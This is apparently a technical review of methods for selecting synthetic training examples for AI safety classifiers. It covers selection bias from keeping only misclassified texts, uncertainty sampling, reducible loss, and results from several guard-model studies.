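| 70% | unsafe | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 90% | unsafe | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A correct "safe" decision changes to "unsafe" when the unsafe share is above 1/(2 + N/n), where N is the number of generated texts and n is the number of seeds. For the same N, that limit is 14% with 200 seeds and 4.5% with 50. If a generator writes eight texts per seed, as DuoGuard's does, and no other filter removes any, the limit is 10%.

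The first row shows why training only on misclassified examples can still work. If a text's wording determines its label and the classifier can learn to recognize that wording, the true odds are zero or infinite, and multiplying them by a factor doesn't change them. The distortion affects only texts that the classifier still can't separate by label after retraining. A larger model can separate more of them, so the distortion should affect it less.

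### Why a new threshold may not undo the shift

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the texts it scores at 0.4 are unsafe. Training only on misclassified examples breaks this calibration. With 200 seeds, it raises scores of 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers scores of 0.9 to 0.6, so ambiguous texts get similar scores near the middle. With 50 seeds, the classifier ranks the mostly safe group above the mostly unsafe one, and no single threshold can correct that.

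Choosing a new threshold helps when most of the failures are on one side of the old one, because retraining then moves all the scores in the same direction. In the Apple study, F1 fell while AUPR rose, which looks like a shift of this kind.

Adding only failures can greatly change the class balance within a rare kind of prompt while leaving the overall balance almost unchanged. Suppose half of the 50,000 seed examples are unsafe, and the 800 failures consist of 600 false alarms and 200 missed unsafe texts. Adding them changes the overall unsafe share from 50% to 49.6%, but the unsafe share within a rare kind of prompt can still go from 10% to 70%.

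Selection can also change which features a simple model relies on. In an invented example from Fithian and Hastie, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. Their model gives oatmeal the same effect for everyone. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the whole population, but by 0.44 when fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, because people without a family history then count for more. Subtracting a constant from every score would not fix that error. Neural classifiers are much more flexible than this model, but a small one may have the same problem with distinctions it cannot represent.

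### Categories and languages

The failures also cover a different mix of subjects from the pool. Suppose the pool of 10,000 texts has ten harm categories of equal size, and the classifier gets 240 of the 1,000 self-harm texts wrong. Self-harm then makes up 30% of the 800 failures, compared with 10% of the pool. The developer may want this, since the classifier most needs improvement on self-harm texts.

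For example, the table shows each language's share of the seed data and of the synthetic data from DuoGuard's first round, as reported by Deng and colleagues.

| Language | Seed data | First-round synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.4% | 13% |
| French | 8.9% | 27% |
| Spanish | 5.2% | 24% |
| German | 4.5% | 35% |

The paper does not report the language mix of the pool before selection, so part of the shift may come from how much text was requested in each language. If the amounts were equal, the classifier got German texts wrong about 2.7 times as often as English ones.

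This shift probably helped. The evaluation averages each of the four languages separately, so German counts as much as English, and a new German text adds more than a new English one because there are only 92,793 German seeds, compared with 1.68 million English ones. But a developer could get the same mix by drawing random texts with a quota for each language. The shift can also hurt performance. When Deng and colleagues added Spanish and German seeds to a classifier trained on English and French, scores rose in the new languages but fell slightly overall, which they attribute to the smaller share of English and French.

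A change in the language mix becomes a problem when most of the new texts in a language have the same label. If a classifier misses unsafe German texts but raises few false alarms in German, nearly all the German failures will be unsafe, and the retrained classifier may treat German itself as a warning sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar problem caused by translation. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned to flag non-Latin scripts. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated safe examples too, but at one point safe translations grew to 65.6% of the pool, and the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts on English benchmarks. The released version limits how many examples each language can contribute.

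### Length and style

Keeping only misclassified examples creates another possible shortcut. The old classifier's decision differs from the label on every synthetic text added, but matches it on most of the seed texts, so anything that distinguishes generated text from human text, such as tidier grammar, predicts when the old decision is wrong. A new classifier could fit this training set by keeping the old decisions on text that looks human and reversing them on text that looks generated. It would do well on new failures from the same generator without learning anything about real prompts.

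Keep-all makes this shortcut useless, because the old classifier labels 92% of the generated texts correctly in the running example. A developer who uses misclassified-only can check for the shortcut by running the new classifier on the 9,200 texts she discarded. If it gets many of them wrong, it has probably learned something false from the added failures.

Length can mislead a classifier in the same way, for example if most of the unsafe texts it misses are long role-plays. DuoGuard's 200-character limit keeps each text close to the length of its seed but does not control style. HaloGuard controls both by modeling generated prompts on real ones and adjusting for its generator's tendency to write longer texts than requested. It also applies the same role-play frames, encodings and formats to harmful and harmless prompts, so that the classifier cannot use them to predict the label.

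### Keeping some of the correct texts

The simplest remedy is to add a random share r of the texts that the classifier got right. The factor then becomes (n + N)/(n + rN). With 50 seeds, setting r to 10% lowers the factor from 21 to 7 and the score for the painkiller questions from 0.70 to 0.44. With r = 25%, the score is 0.28. HASTE's 3:2 mix of seeds and missed attacks does not test this remedy, because the researchers used it to prompt the generator.

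Importance weights remove the rest of the distortion. If the developer keeps one in ten of the correctly classified texts and counts each one ten times in the loss, the factor returns to 1. Fithian and Hastie note that weighting corrects the bias but adds random error, since fewer examples represent many. Weighting cannot correct strict misclassified-only selection, because that method never keeps any correctly classified texts to weight.

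Fithian and Hastie's own method is closer to learning from mistakes. It keeps each example with probability |y − p|, the gap between the example's label (1 or 0) and the old model's score. The same gap scales the example's gradient. Of the 1,000 new painkiller questions, each with a score of 0.1, the method keeps about 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Half of these are unsafe, so a model trained on them gives a score of 0.5, which is a logit of 0. Adding back the old model's logit, ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, restores the score to 0.1.

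The correction also works here if the old score was wrong. With an old score of 0.02, the method keeps 98 unsafe questions and 18 safe ones. The new odds are 98/18, and multiplying them by the old odds of 0.02/0.98 gives odds of 1/9, which is again a probability of 10%.

For the pool of 10,000, with the average values of |y − p| used earlier, this method would keep about 640 failures and 184 correctly classified texts. The total of 824 is almost the same as for misclassified-only. If the new model is correctly specified and the old model is accurate and independent of the data, the estimate has exactly twice the variance of one from the full dataset. Keeping examples at up to five times the basic rate, with suitable weights, reduces the excess variance from 100% to 20%. A developer could adapt the method to a neural classifier by subtracting the old logit from the new one when computing the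 loss on selected texts, but she would need to test it because the guarantees apply only to logistic regression.

Quotas stop one subject or one model's style from dominating the training data. *SingGuard-NSFA*, which trains a classifier for attacks on AI agents, kept about 1,000 texts from one stage of generation for each specific risk, balanced across the models that wrote them. But a quota of 100 painkiller questions would not balance the labels if all 100 were unsafe, so a developer who selects failures needs a quota for each label within each category.

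### A test on a production classifier

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, compared several training mixes drawn from the same pool of generated texts. They work on a 1.7-billion-parameter safety classifier at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company. When a new threat gets past the classifier, language models write about 4,000 texts, half harmful and half benign, and checks remove malformed or mislabelled ones. The current classifier then judges each remaining text eight times with some randomness. A text counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less.

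The system keeps all the hard texts and some easy ones. For each label, it keeps 25% or 50% as many easy texts as hard ones, with the higher rate for the label that the classifier handles better. Ming and colleagues tested this mix, its reverse and two simpler rules. They used gambling requests, which the classifier mostly missed, and role-play prompts, which it mostly blocked whether they were harmful or not.

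| Threat | Texts added | Number | Harmful caught | Benign flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | none | 0 | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Gambling | all | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Gambling | hard only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Gambling | hard and easy, rates reversed | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| Gambling | hard and easy, chosen rates | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |
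| Role-play | none | 0 | 97.38% | 66.87% | 84.12 |
| Role-play | all | 4,000 | 97.62% | 1.40% | 98.46 |
| Role-play | hard only | 1,674 | 89.37% | 3.11% | 89.37 |
| Role-play | hard and easy, rates reversed | 2,368 | 95.32% | 1.40% | 97.26 |
| Role-play | hard and easy, chosen rates | 2,235 | 97.70% | 1.71% | 98.44 |

For both threats, training on the whole pool worked better than training on only the hard texts, the opposite of DuoGuard's result. The selection rules differed slightly, since the hard texts here include some that the classifier got right with low confidence. Two other differences may explain the conflict. All 4,000 texts had passed the same quality checks, whereas DuoGuard's full pool may have been unfiltered. These threats were also new to the classifier, so it had few earlier examples to balance the failures, and the selection formula predicts the most damage in that situation.

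The printed F1 for role-play with hard texts only is probably wrong. It equals the share of harmful texts caught and doesn't fit the other figures, which imply an F1 of about 93.6. With that F1, the loss compared with the full pool would be about 5 points instead of 9.

Training on hard texts alone made both kinds of error more common. For gambling, the classifier missed 10.1% of harmful texts instead of 3.1% and flagged 8.8% of benign ones instead of 2.0%. If its scores had simply shifted, one error rate would have risen and the other fallen. Because both rose, changing the threshold could not have fully fixed the problem.

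Ming and colleagues attribute the improvement to the direction of the rebalancing. The gambling results support this, since reversing the rates led to five times as many false alarms. But the role-play results suggest that simply including easy texts mattered more. The set sizes and sampling rates imply that about 34% of the hard role-play texts were harmful. The chosen mix raises that share to 38%, and the reversed mix lowers it to 30%. Although the reversed mix is less balanced than the hard texts alone, the classifier trained on it caught more harmful prompts and flagged fewer benign ones.

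The experiment didn't include a random subset of the same size for comparison, and the table shows no repeated runs. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, because for role-play the chosen mix matched the full pool with 2,235 texts. For the deployed system, the main benefit over keeping all the data is a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round.

### Matched benign examples

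Pairs of similar texts with opposite labels can teach the classifier to tell apart the members of an ambiguous group, whereas mixing and weighting only correct the group's proportions. For each harmful subcategory, HaloGuard's generator writes benign prompts on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. A request for help with arson, for example, might be paired with a question about how investigators detect it. Of the 1.26 million examples in *HaloGuard 1.0*, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts. The two harmless groups address different mistakes, since a classifier can wrongly block a chemistry lesson because of its subject or an everyday request because of an odd format.

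*SingGuard-NSFA* also uses pairs, but for each type of attack it includes no more benign counterparts than attacks, to avoid skewing the data. It then adds examples of other attacks and ordinary safe text, up to three negatives for each positive. For prompt injection, this gives 106,265 attacks, 88,400 benign counterparts, 99,724 examples of other attacks and 115,197 ordinary texts.

Ming and colleagues choose the benign half of the data to suit the threat. For a new harmful subject, every benign text is on that subject, so the classifier cannot separate harmful from benign texts by topic. For a new style of jailbreak, most of the benign texts are ordinary requests rewritten in that style, and 20–30% are harder cases.

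None of these three projects reports training the same classifier with and without the pairs. HaloGuard's benchmark results compare finished classifiers, and SingGuard's data experiment compares two methods of generation. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trained a model to decide whether a question is clear or needs clarification. When the training data excluded clear questions that looked ambiguous, the model recognised only 35.4% of such questions in the test set as clear, while its detection of truly ambiguous ones rose to 97.1%. The removal also left fewer clear examples overall, which could account for some of the change.

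Matched examples are not always necessary. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training a model to refuse questions that can't be answered from the image. Training with random images, mostly from other domains, suppressed unsupported answers just as effectively as training with carefully matched ones. Using matched images was associated with higher accuracy on real images, however, so they may be useful for preserving good answers.

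A developer who generates pairs of unsafe questions and safe counterparts can still select for failures by keeping both texts whenever the classifier gets either one wrong. In the painkiller example with 50 seeds, this adds 100 unsafe questions and 100 safe counterparts. Unsafe questions then make up 42% of the training set, compared with 70% when only the misclassified texts are kept, and the classifier can learn from 100 direct contrasts.

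### Forgetting and over-blocking

Ming and colleagues updated their classifier six times, each time retraining the base model on everything they had kept from earlier rounds. Its average F1 on six general benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, it rose from 79.7 to 82.7. F1 on the first new threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, was 96.65 after the first update and 96.24 after the last. This is good evidence that repeated updates don't have to cause forgetting, at least when the training set includes old data and easy examples.

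In the fifth update, Ming and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning that gives the most weight to examples the classifier still gets wrong. F1 rose on all five threats the classifier had trained on, including by 5 points on role-play. But F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on a sixth threat it had not yet been trained on, harmful requests disguised as mathematics. This is a single result, and the same stage had raised the score on an unseen threat in the first update, but it suggests that it is worth testing on threats outside the training data after each round.

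A classifier can still over-block after training on a carefully balanced dataset. The smaller HaloGuard model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in European and Semitic languages. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 26.7% of the European and Semitic data, which doesn't fit the developers' explanation that the first two groups have too little harmful text. The Indic data also have the largest share of harmless examples close to a harmful topic. Something else must be causing the false alarms, perhaps the quality of the translations or the base model's weaker performance in those languages.

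False alarms can also return when the test data come from a different source. The false-positive rate of SingGuard's largest model, calculated from its precision and recall, is about 4% on SingGuard's own query benchmark but about 33% on a benchmark adapted from five public datasets. Recall on the adapted benchmark is still 97.6%.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

A developer should choose the threshold again after retraining, whichever texts she adds, using messages not selected for difficulty. Measuring false alarms this way takes little reviewing. If a classifier flags 1% of 10,000 random messages, reviewers need to read only those 100, and the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

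Recall is much harder to measure, because if 0.05% of messages are unsafe, a sample of 10,000 contains only about five unsafe ones. The developer can use ordinary traffic to find a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate, then measure recall at that threshold on a separate collection of unsafe texts. HaloGuard's developers set a threshold for each label on held-out data, so they can favour recall for the most dangerous categories and fewer false alarms for the rest.

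The labels in that separate collection need checking too. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors on English benchmarks and judged that 77% of the prompts labelled harmful that it missed were harmless, while only 3% of its apparent false alarms were harmful. They applied their own policy, which favours their classifier. But if benchmarks do label too much text as harmful, a developer who lowers the threshold to catch more of it will block legitimate requests while her measured recall improves.

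## Which selection rules do better than a right-or-wrong test?

A right-or-wrong test does not distinguish a near miss from a confident mistake, or a difficult text from a mislabelled one. Several other rules use more of the information in a classifier's output. Reducible loss, which compares the classifier's loss on an example with a second model's loss on the same example, has the best evidence. In image experiments where a tenth of the labels were wrong, it did better than random selection, while choosing the examples with the highest loss did far worse. There is less evidence from safety classifiers.

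### Texts near the threshold

Uncertainty sampling picks the texts with the smallest margins,

m(x) = |s(x) − 0.5|,

where s(x) is the score for "unsafe". Because it ignores the assigned label, a wrong label does not make a text more likely to be picked. If 5% of labels are wrong throughout the pool of 10,000, the 800 texts nearest the threshold have about 40 wrong labels, compared with 483 among the 800 failures. The real number would probably be higher than 40, since borderline texts are the ones a generator is most likely to mislabel.

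Uncertainty sampling ignores the label, so it also avoids the distortion that selecting only misclassified examples causes in ambiguous groups. If 10% of the painkiller questions are unsafe, about 10% of those selected will be unsafe too, however many the developer keeps. But uncertainty sampling misses mistakes that the classifier makes confidently.

In 2022, Markov and colleagues used uncertainty sampling to help choose which production texts people should label for OpenAI's moderation classifier. They also sampled at random and from texts that scored above a threshold for some category of harm. To compare this mix with random sampling alone, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production texts, chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the classifier.

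About 40% of the texts chosen by the mix were unsafe in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. At those rates, the 6,000 texts from three rounds would include about 40 hateful threats with the mix and two with random sampling. AUPR on production texts also improved more with the mix in every category.

Much of this benefit came from finding rare unsafe texts in ordinary traffic, and the high-scoring part of the mix might have found them without uncertainty sampling. A developer with a generator can request 2,000 hateful threats instead of searching for them. The result is therefore better evidence for how to choose texts for people to label than for how to choose examples from a pool that already has labels.

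Markov and colleagues also added generated text in bulk, with labels taken from the prompts. When they added twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, the classifier got worse, which they attribute to label noise. They also tried a curated set of 69,000 synthetic examples, which included template sentences that made the same negative claim about either a group of people or an object such as a blanket. With this set, average AUPR rose from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful content but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for graphic violence.

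### Spreading the selection across clusters

Uncertain texts often resemble one another. A classifier that is unsure about one question on mixing cleaning products will probably be unsure about 50 paraphrases of it, and uncertainty sampling may pick them all. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's family of safety classifiers, used a method called Cluster-Margin to avoid this:

1. Compute an embedding of each text with BERT, and group similar texts into clusters.
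2. Use an existing language model to estimate the probability that each text violates a policy, and compute its margin.
3. Keep the texts with the smallest margins, along with 10% of the high-margin texts in case the model is confidently wrong.
4. Take texts from each cluster in turn until the batch is full.

Suppose the uncertain texts form three clusters of 900, 90 and 10, and the developer wants 60 texts. Picking one text from each cluster in turn until they have 60 gives 25, 25 and 10, while a random draw would give about 54, five and one. The Apple study's similarity filter also used embeddings, but it kept texts that resembled real prompts and did not remove near copies.

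Google's developers selected 15,000 examples from a pool of 120,000 synthetic ones and 14,000 from an existing dataset. They had three people label each selected example and used 10,500 for training. On two public benchmarks, their 9-billion-parameter model had an average AUPR of about 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the first Llama Guard, which had a similar amount of training data. The two classifiers had different base models and labels, so the gap does not show how much the selection method helped.

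### Texts whose scores change during training

Another way to find difficult examples is to watch how the classifier's prediction changes over training. Let p_e be the probability that it gives the assigned label after epoch e, where an epoch is one pass through the data. Over E epochs, the confidence μ and variability σ are

μ = (1/E) Σ p_e and σ = √((1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²).

An easy text has high confidence and low variability. If the probabilities over four epochs are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the confidence is 0.55 and the variability is 0.30, so the text is ambiguous. If they are 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.04, both numbers are low, and the text may be mislabelled or too hard for the classifier to learn. Selecting for high variability leaves out both the easy texts and the ones the classifier never learns.

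In *SYNTHESIZRR*, Divekar and Durrett (2024) tested this rule on synthetic text for classifying news articles, headlines and product reviews. They generated text both by giving a language model 32 examples to imitate and by giving it a different retrieved document to rewrite each time. The second method produced more varied text. They then removed the 17% of examples with the lowest variability from each dataset and trained a classifier on the rest.

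With the retrieved documents, average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the language model and the prompt. With the imitated examples, it fell by 1.2 points for text from Claude Instant and 27.6 points for text from Llama 2. On headlines, accuracy with the Llama 2 text fell from 73.7% to 37.6%. Losing a sixth of the data should not halve accuracy, so the filter may have removed most of some categories, or training may have failed.

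The gains are also uncertain. Divekar and Durrett write that they retrained DistilBERT, a small model, but they measure the changes against scores from DeBERTa, a larger one. They also did not test removing a random 17% of the examples. The results still suggest that the same filter can help a varied pool and damage a repetitive one, in which most examples are easy.

Their label check also gives a reason not to judge a pool only by how many of its labels match a good classifier's predictions. For product reviews written by Llama 2, the predictions of a classifier trained on real data matched 88.1% of the labels on the imitated examples and 72.1% of those on the rewritten documents. Yet training on the rewritten documents gave higher accuracy, 72.4% compared with 68.6% for the imitated examples.

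### Right on some attempts and wrong on others

Some safety classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their answers to the same example can vary between attempts. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used this variation to select training examples. They took about 127,000 examples from four existing safety datasets, had GPT-4o write reasoning that led to each label, and fine-tuned Llama models on this data. They then ran each model several times on every example and kept the examples it got right on some runs and wrong on others.

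If the model gives the assigned label with probability q, the chance that k attempts include both kinds of answer is

1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k.

With four attempts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 87% when q is 0.55 or 0.45, and 11% when q is 0.97 or 0.03, so the rule behaves much like uncertainty sampling. It usually leaves out a text that the model gets wrong every time, which may be mislabelled. Sangfor counts such texts as hard and keeps them for its production classifier.

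From each selected example, Liu and colleagues made a preference pair with one right and one wrong answer, then trained the model to prefer the right one. They weighted each pair by

α = 1 + Norm(k_wrong − k_right, γ),

where k_wrong and k_right count the two kinds of answer and Norm scales the difference to lie between −γ and γ. They set γ to 0.2, so weights range from 0.8 to 1.2 and the hardest pair counts at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest. This is a mild push towards failures. In the painkiller example, misclassified-only multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 6 or 21.

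They also trained three more models on different subsets of the data and added the examples on which those models disagreed. The table shows F1 averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| Labels and reasoning | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| Then pairs from the model's own mixed answers | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
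| Then pairs from several models' mixed answers | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

Most of the improvement came from the reasoning. Training on the selected pairs added only 0.7 to 1.0 points. For the smallest model, it lowered F1 on harmful prompts from 78.57 to 77.18 while raising F1 on refusals by 3 points. The pairs also gave the models extra training, and Liu and colleagues did not compare weighted pairs with unweighted ones. Random selection would be harder to test, because only examples with both a right and a wrong answer can supply a pair.

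Leaving out the texts that a model always gets wrong may matter even for human-labelled data. When three annotators reviewed a sample of the 8-billion-parameter model's apparent errors on the benchmarks, their corrections raised its average F1 from 84.09 to 90.98. The corrected score is probably too high, since the annotators saw the model's explanations and reviewed only its errors, but the increase suggests that many of the apparent errors were due to wrong labels.

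### Filtering by gradient variance

GenDataAgent, the image method that generates variations on difficult photographs, also filters what it generates. Li and colleagues save the classifier after 10, 20 and 30 epochs. For each generated image, they compute the gradient G of the logit for its class with respect to the pixels at each of these checkpoints. The score is

VoG = √(⅓[(G₁₀ − μ)² + (G₂₀ − μ)² + (G₃₀ − μ)²]),

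where μ is the average of the three gradients. They discard the lowest-scoring images in each class. Their reasoning is that an image resembling the real data produces large gradients at first and smaller ones as the classifier learns, while an outlier's gradients change less.

Adding this filter to the rest of the method raised accuracy by 0.9 points on two of six image datasets, by 0.1 and 0.2 points on two others, and not at all on the remaining two. Text has no pixels, so a safety developer would need to compute gradients with respect to word embeddings instead, which this experiment did not test.

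Li and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which photographs to vary. Choosing those with the lowest probability for the correct class gave accuracy 0 to 0.9 points higher than choosing those with the highest entropy. Unlike entropy, the probability of the correct class depends on the label, so the first rule can pick photographs that the model confidently misclassifies. But these were real photographs from standard collections, and the advantage could disappear if many of the labels were wrong.

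### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, started from what a developer wants a training example to do, which is to improve predictions on data outside the training set. Let H be a separate set of labelled examples, called the holdout set, and D the data the classifier has already trained on. Training on every candidate (x, y) and measuring the effect on H would take far too long, but Bayes' theorem gives

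log p(H | D, (x, y)) − log p(H | D) = log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D),

where p(H | …) is the probability the model gives to the holdout labels. The left side is the improvement on the holdout set from learning the example. The right side is the improvement on the example from learning the holdout set, which needs no training on the example itself.

In practice, they train a reference model R on the holdout set alone and compute the reducible loss,

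r(x, y) = L_C(x, y) − L_R(x, y),

where L_C is the current classifier's loss and L_R is the reference model's. Here are scores for three texts with invented probabilities:

| Text | Assigned label | Probability of that label: classifier, reference | Loss: classifier, reference | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooking question | safe | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.03, 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Coded request for drugs | unsafe | 0.10, 0.80 | 2.30, 0.22 | 2.08 |
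| Generator's apology | unsafe | 0.03, 0.04 | 3.51, 3.22 | 0.29 |

Selecting only misclassified examples adds both the drug request and the apology to the training data, and ranking by loss puts the apology first. Ranking by reducible loss puts the drug request far ahead, because the reference model has learned to recognise such requests but has not learned to classify an apology as unsafe. The Apple study's loss band might discard both.

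Mindermann and colleagues applied the rule throughout training. At each step, they drew a large random batch and trained on the highest-scoring tenth. Examples left out could be drawn again in the next epoch. The table shows final accuracy. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Clothing-1M contains a million clothing photographs with noisy labels from the web. The last two datasets are text.

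| Dataset | Random | Highest loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomised | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomised | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 76% | 78% | 80% |

The second row shows most clearly the risk of choosing examples by how wrong the classifier is. With clean labels, the highest-loss rule did slightly better than random selection on CIFAR-10. A modest amount of label noise made it almost useless but did not affect selection by reducible loss. The CIFAR-10 classifiers trained only on the selected examples, so a safety developer who adds misclassified examples to a large seed set should see a much smaller drop.

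On every dataset except Clothing-1M, reducible loss had an advantage because its reference model had trained on examples that the other rules never used. On Clothing-1M, the holdout set was a tenth of the training data and the other rules could use all the training data, so the 2-point gain there is a fairer measure. The time saving was larger, with reducible loss reaching 69% accuracy in two epochs and random selection taking 30.

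### What the reference model has to know

If the reference model also gives the coded drug request a probability of 0.10, the request's reducible loss is zero and the developer discards an example the classifier gets wrong. This is likely if both models learned from the same seed data. The reference model therefore needs examples the classifier has not seen, such as several thousand real prompts with expert-checked labels.

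The reference model doesn't always need to be accurate. On Clothing-1M, a reference model with 62% accuracy helped train classifiers that reached 72%. But those classifiers had only begun to learn the task, so even a weak reference model could identify images they had yet to learn. A finished safety classifier already gets most of the examples right that a weak model does, and the weak model may also fail on the ones the classifier still gets wrong.

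A very strong reference model may correctly classify a harmful request written in an obscure cipher that a 300-million-parameter classifier cannot decode. The example's reducible loss would then stay high in every round, even though the small classifier may never learn it.

Rare harms can also get low reducible-loss scores. Mindermann and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the images. The highest-loss rule picked more images from the rare classes than random selection did. Reducible loss picked somewhat fewer than random selection, because the reference model had been trained on few of them. They suggest that an unbiased holdout set could be used to give all groups equal weight. A safety developer would then need enough examples of each kind of harm in the holdout set, however rare that harm is in ordinary traffic.

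### Groups of texts that a classifier cannot learn

A difficult example may not be useful even if its label is correct. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) trained models to answer questions about images and tested eight methods of choosing which examples to label, including uncertainty sampling and methods that select for diversity. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random selection, and some did worse.

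To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues measured confidence and variability for each example. In the largest collection of human-written questions, between 25% and 30% of examples were low on both, far too many for labelling errors to explain. They read 100 of these examples from each of two datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some questions required reading text in the image or knowing something the image did not show. Others were too vague to have a single answer or needed several steps of reasoning. They call these groups collective outliers. The models remained uncertain about these examples, so the selection methods kept picking them.

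They then ranked the examples by confidence multiplied by variability and removed the lowest-ranked ones. When they removed half of the pool, the selection methods needed only a half to a third as many examples as random selection did. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. The removed half must have included more than the outliers, probably many easy examples too, so the gain may not come entirely from removing what the models could not learn.

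A generated safety pool can contain similar groups, such as encoded text that a small classifier cannot decode, or requests whose meaning depends on an earlier message the classifier never receives. Selecting only misclassified examples can add more of these in every round, because the classifier keeps getting them wrong. Selecting by reducible loss should leave them out if the reference model cannot learn them either.

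Karamcheti and colleagues could only use their filter for analysis, because it requires labels for the whole pool and their methods were meant to avoid labelling everything. A developer with synthetic data already has assigned labels, so she can compute both measures in a single training run on the whole pool. But she cannot tell from low values whether a text is mislabelled or just too hard for her classifier, and only the mislabelled texts are worth correcting.

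### What each rule needs

The table compares what each rule requires and how it handles a mislabeled text when the classifier confidently rejects the label.

| Rule | Uses the assigned label? | Other requirements | Confidently rejected wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified-only | yes | none | adds it |
| Uncertainty sampling | no | none | leaves it out |
| Cluster-Margin | no | embeddings | usually leaves it out |
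| High variability | yes | a training run on the whole pool | leaves it out if confidence stays low |
| Mixed answers | yes | several outputs per text | usually leaves it out |
| Gradient variance | yes | three saved checkpoints | not tested |
| Reducible loss | yes | a reference model and trusted examples | gives it a low score |

Uncertainty sampling takes the least computation, since it needs only the scores that the developer already computes for misclassified-only. Reducible loss takes more when applied at every training step. Scoring a text takes about a third as long as training on it, so choosing the best tenth of each batch adds a little over three times the training time. Even so, on Clothing-1M, reducible loss needed 2.7 times less computation than random selection to reach the same peak accuracy, including the computation used to train the reference model.

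A developer without a separate holdout set can split the training data in half, train a small reference model on each half, and use each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. Mindermann and colleagues found that this also speeds up training. It protects less well against systematic labelling errors that appear in both halves, because each reference model will learn them.

Markov and colleagues used the same kind of split to look for bad labels. They flagged every example whose label disagreed with the model trained on the other half, then had people check a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all the flagged examples. By the formula for the mislabelled share of disagreements, a 95% accurate model would reach 30% when only 2.2% of all labels were wrong.
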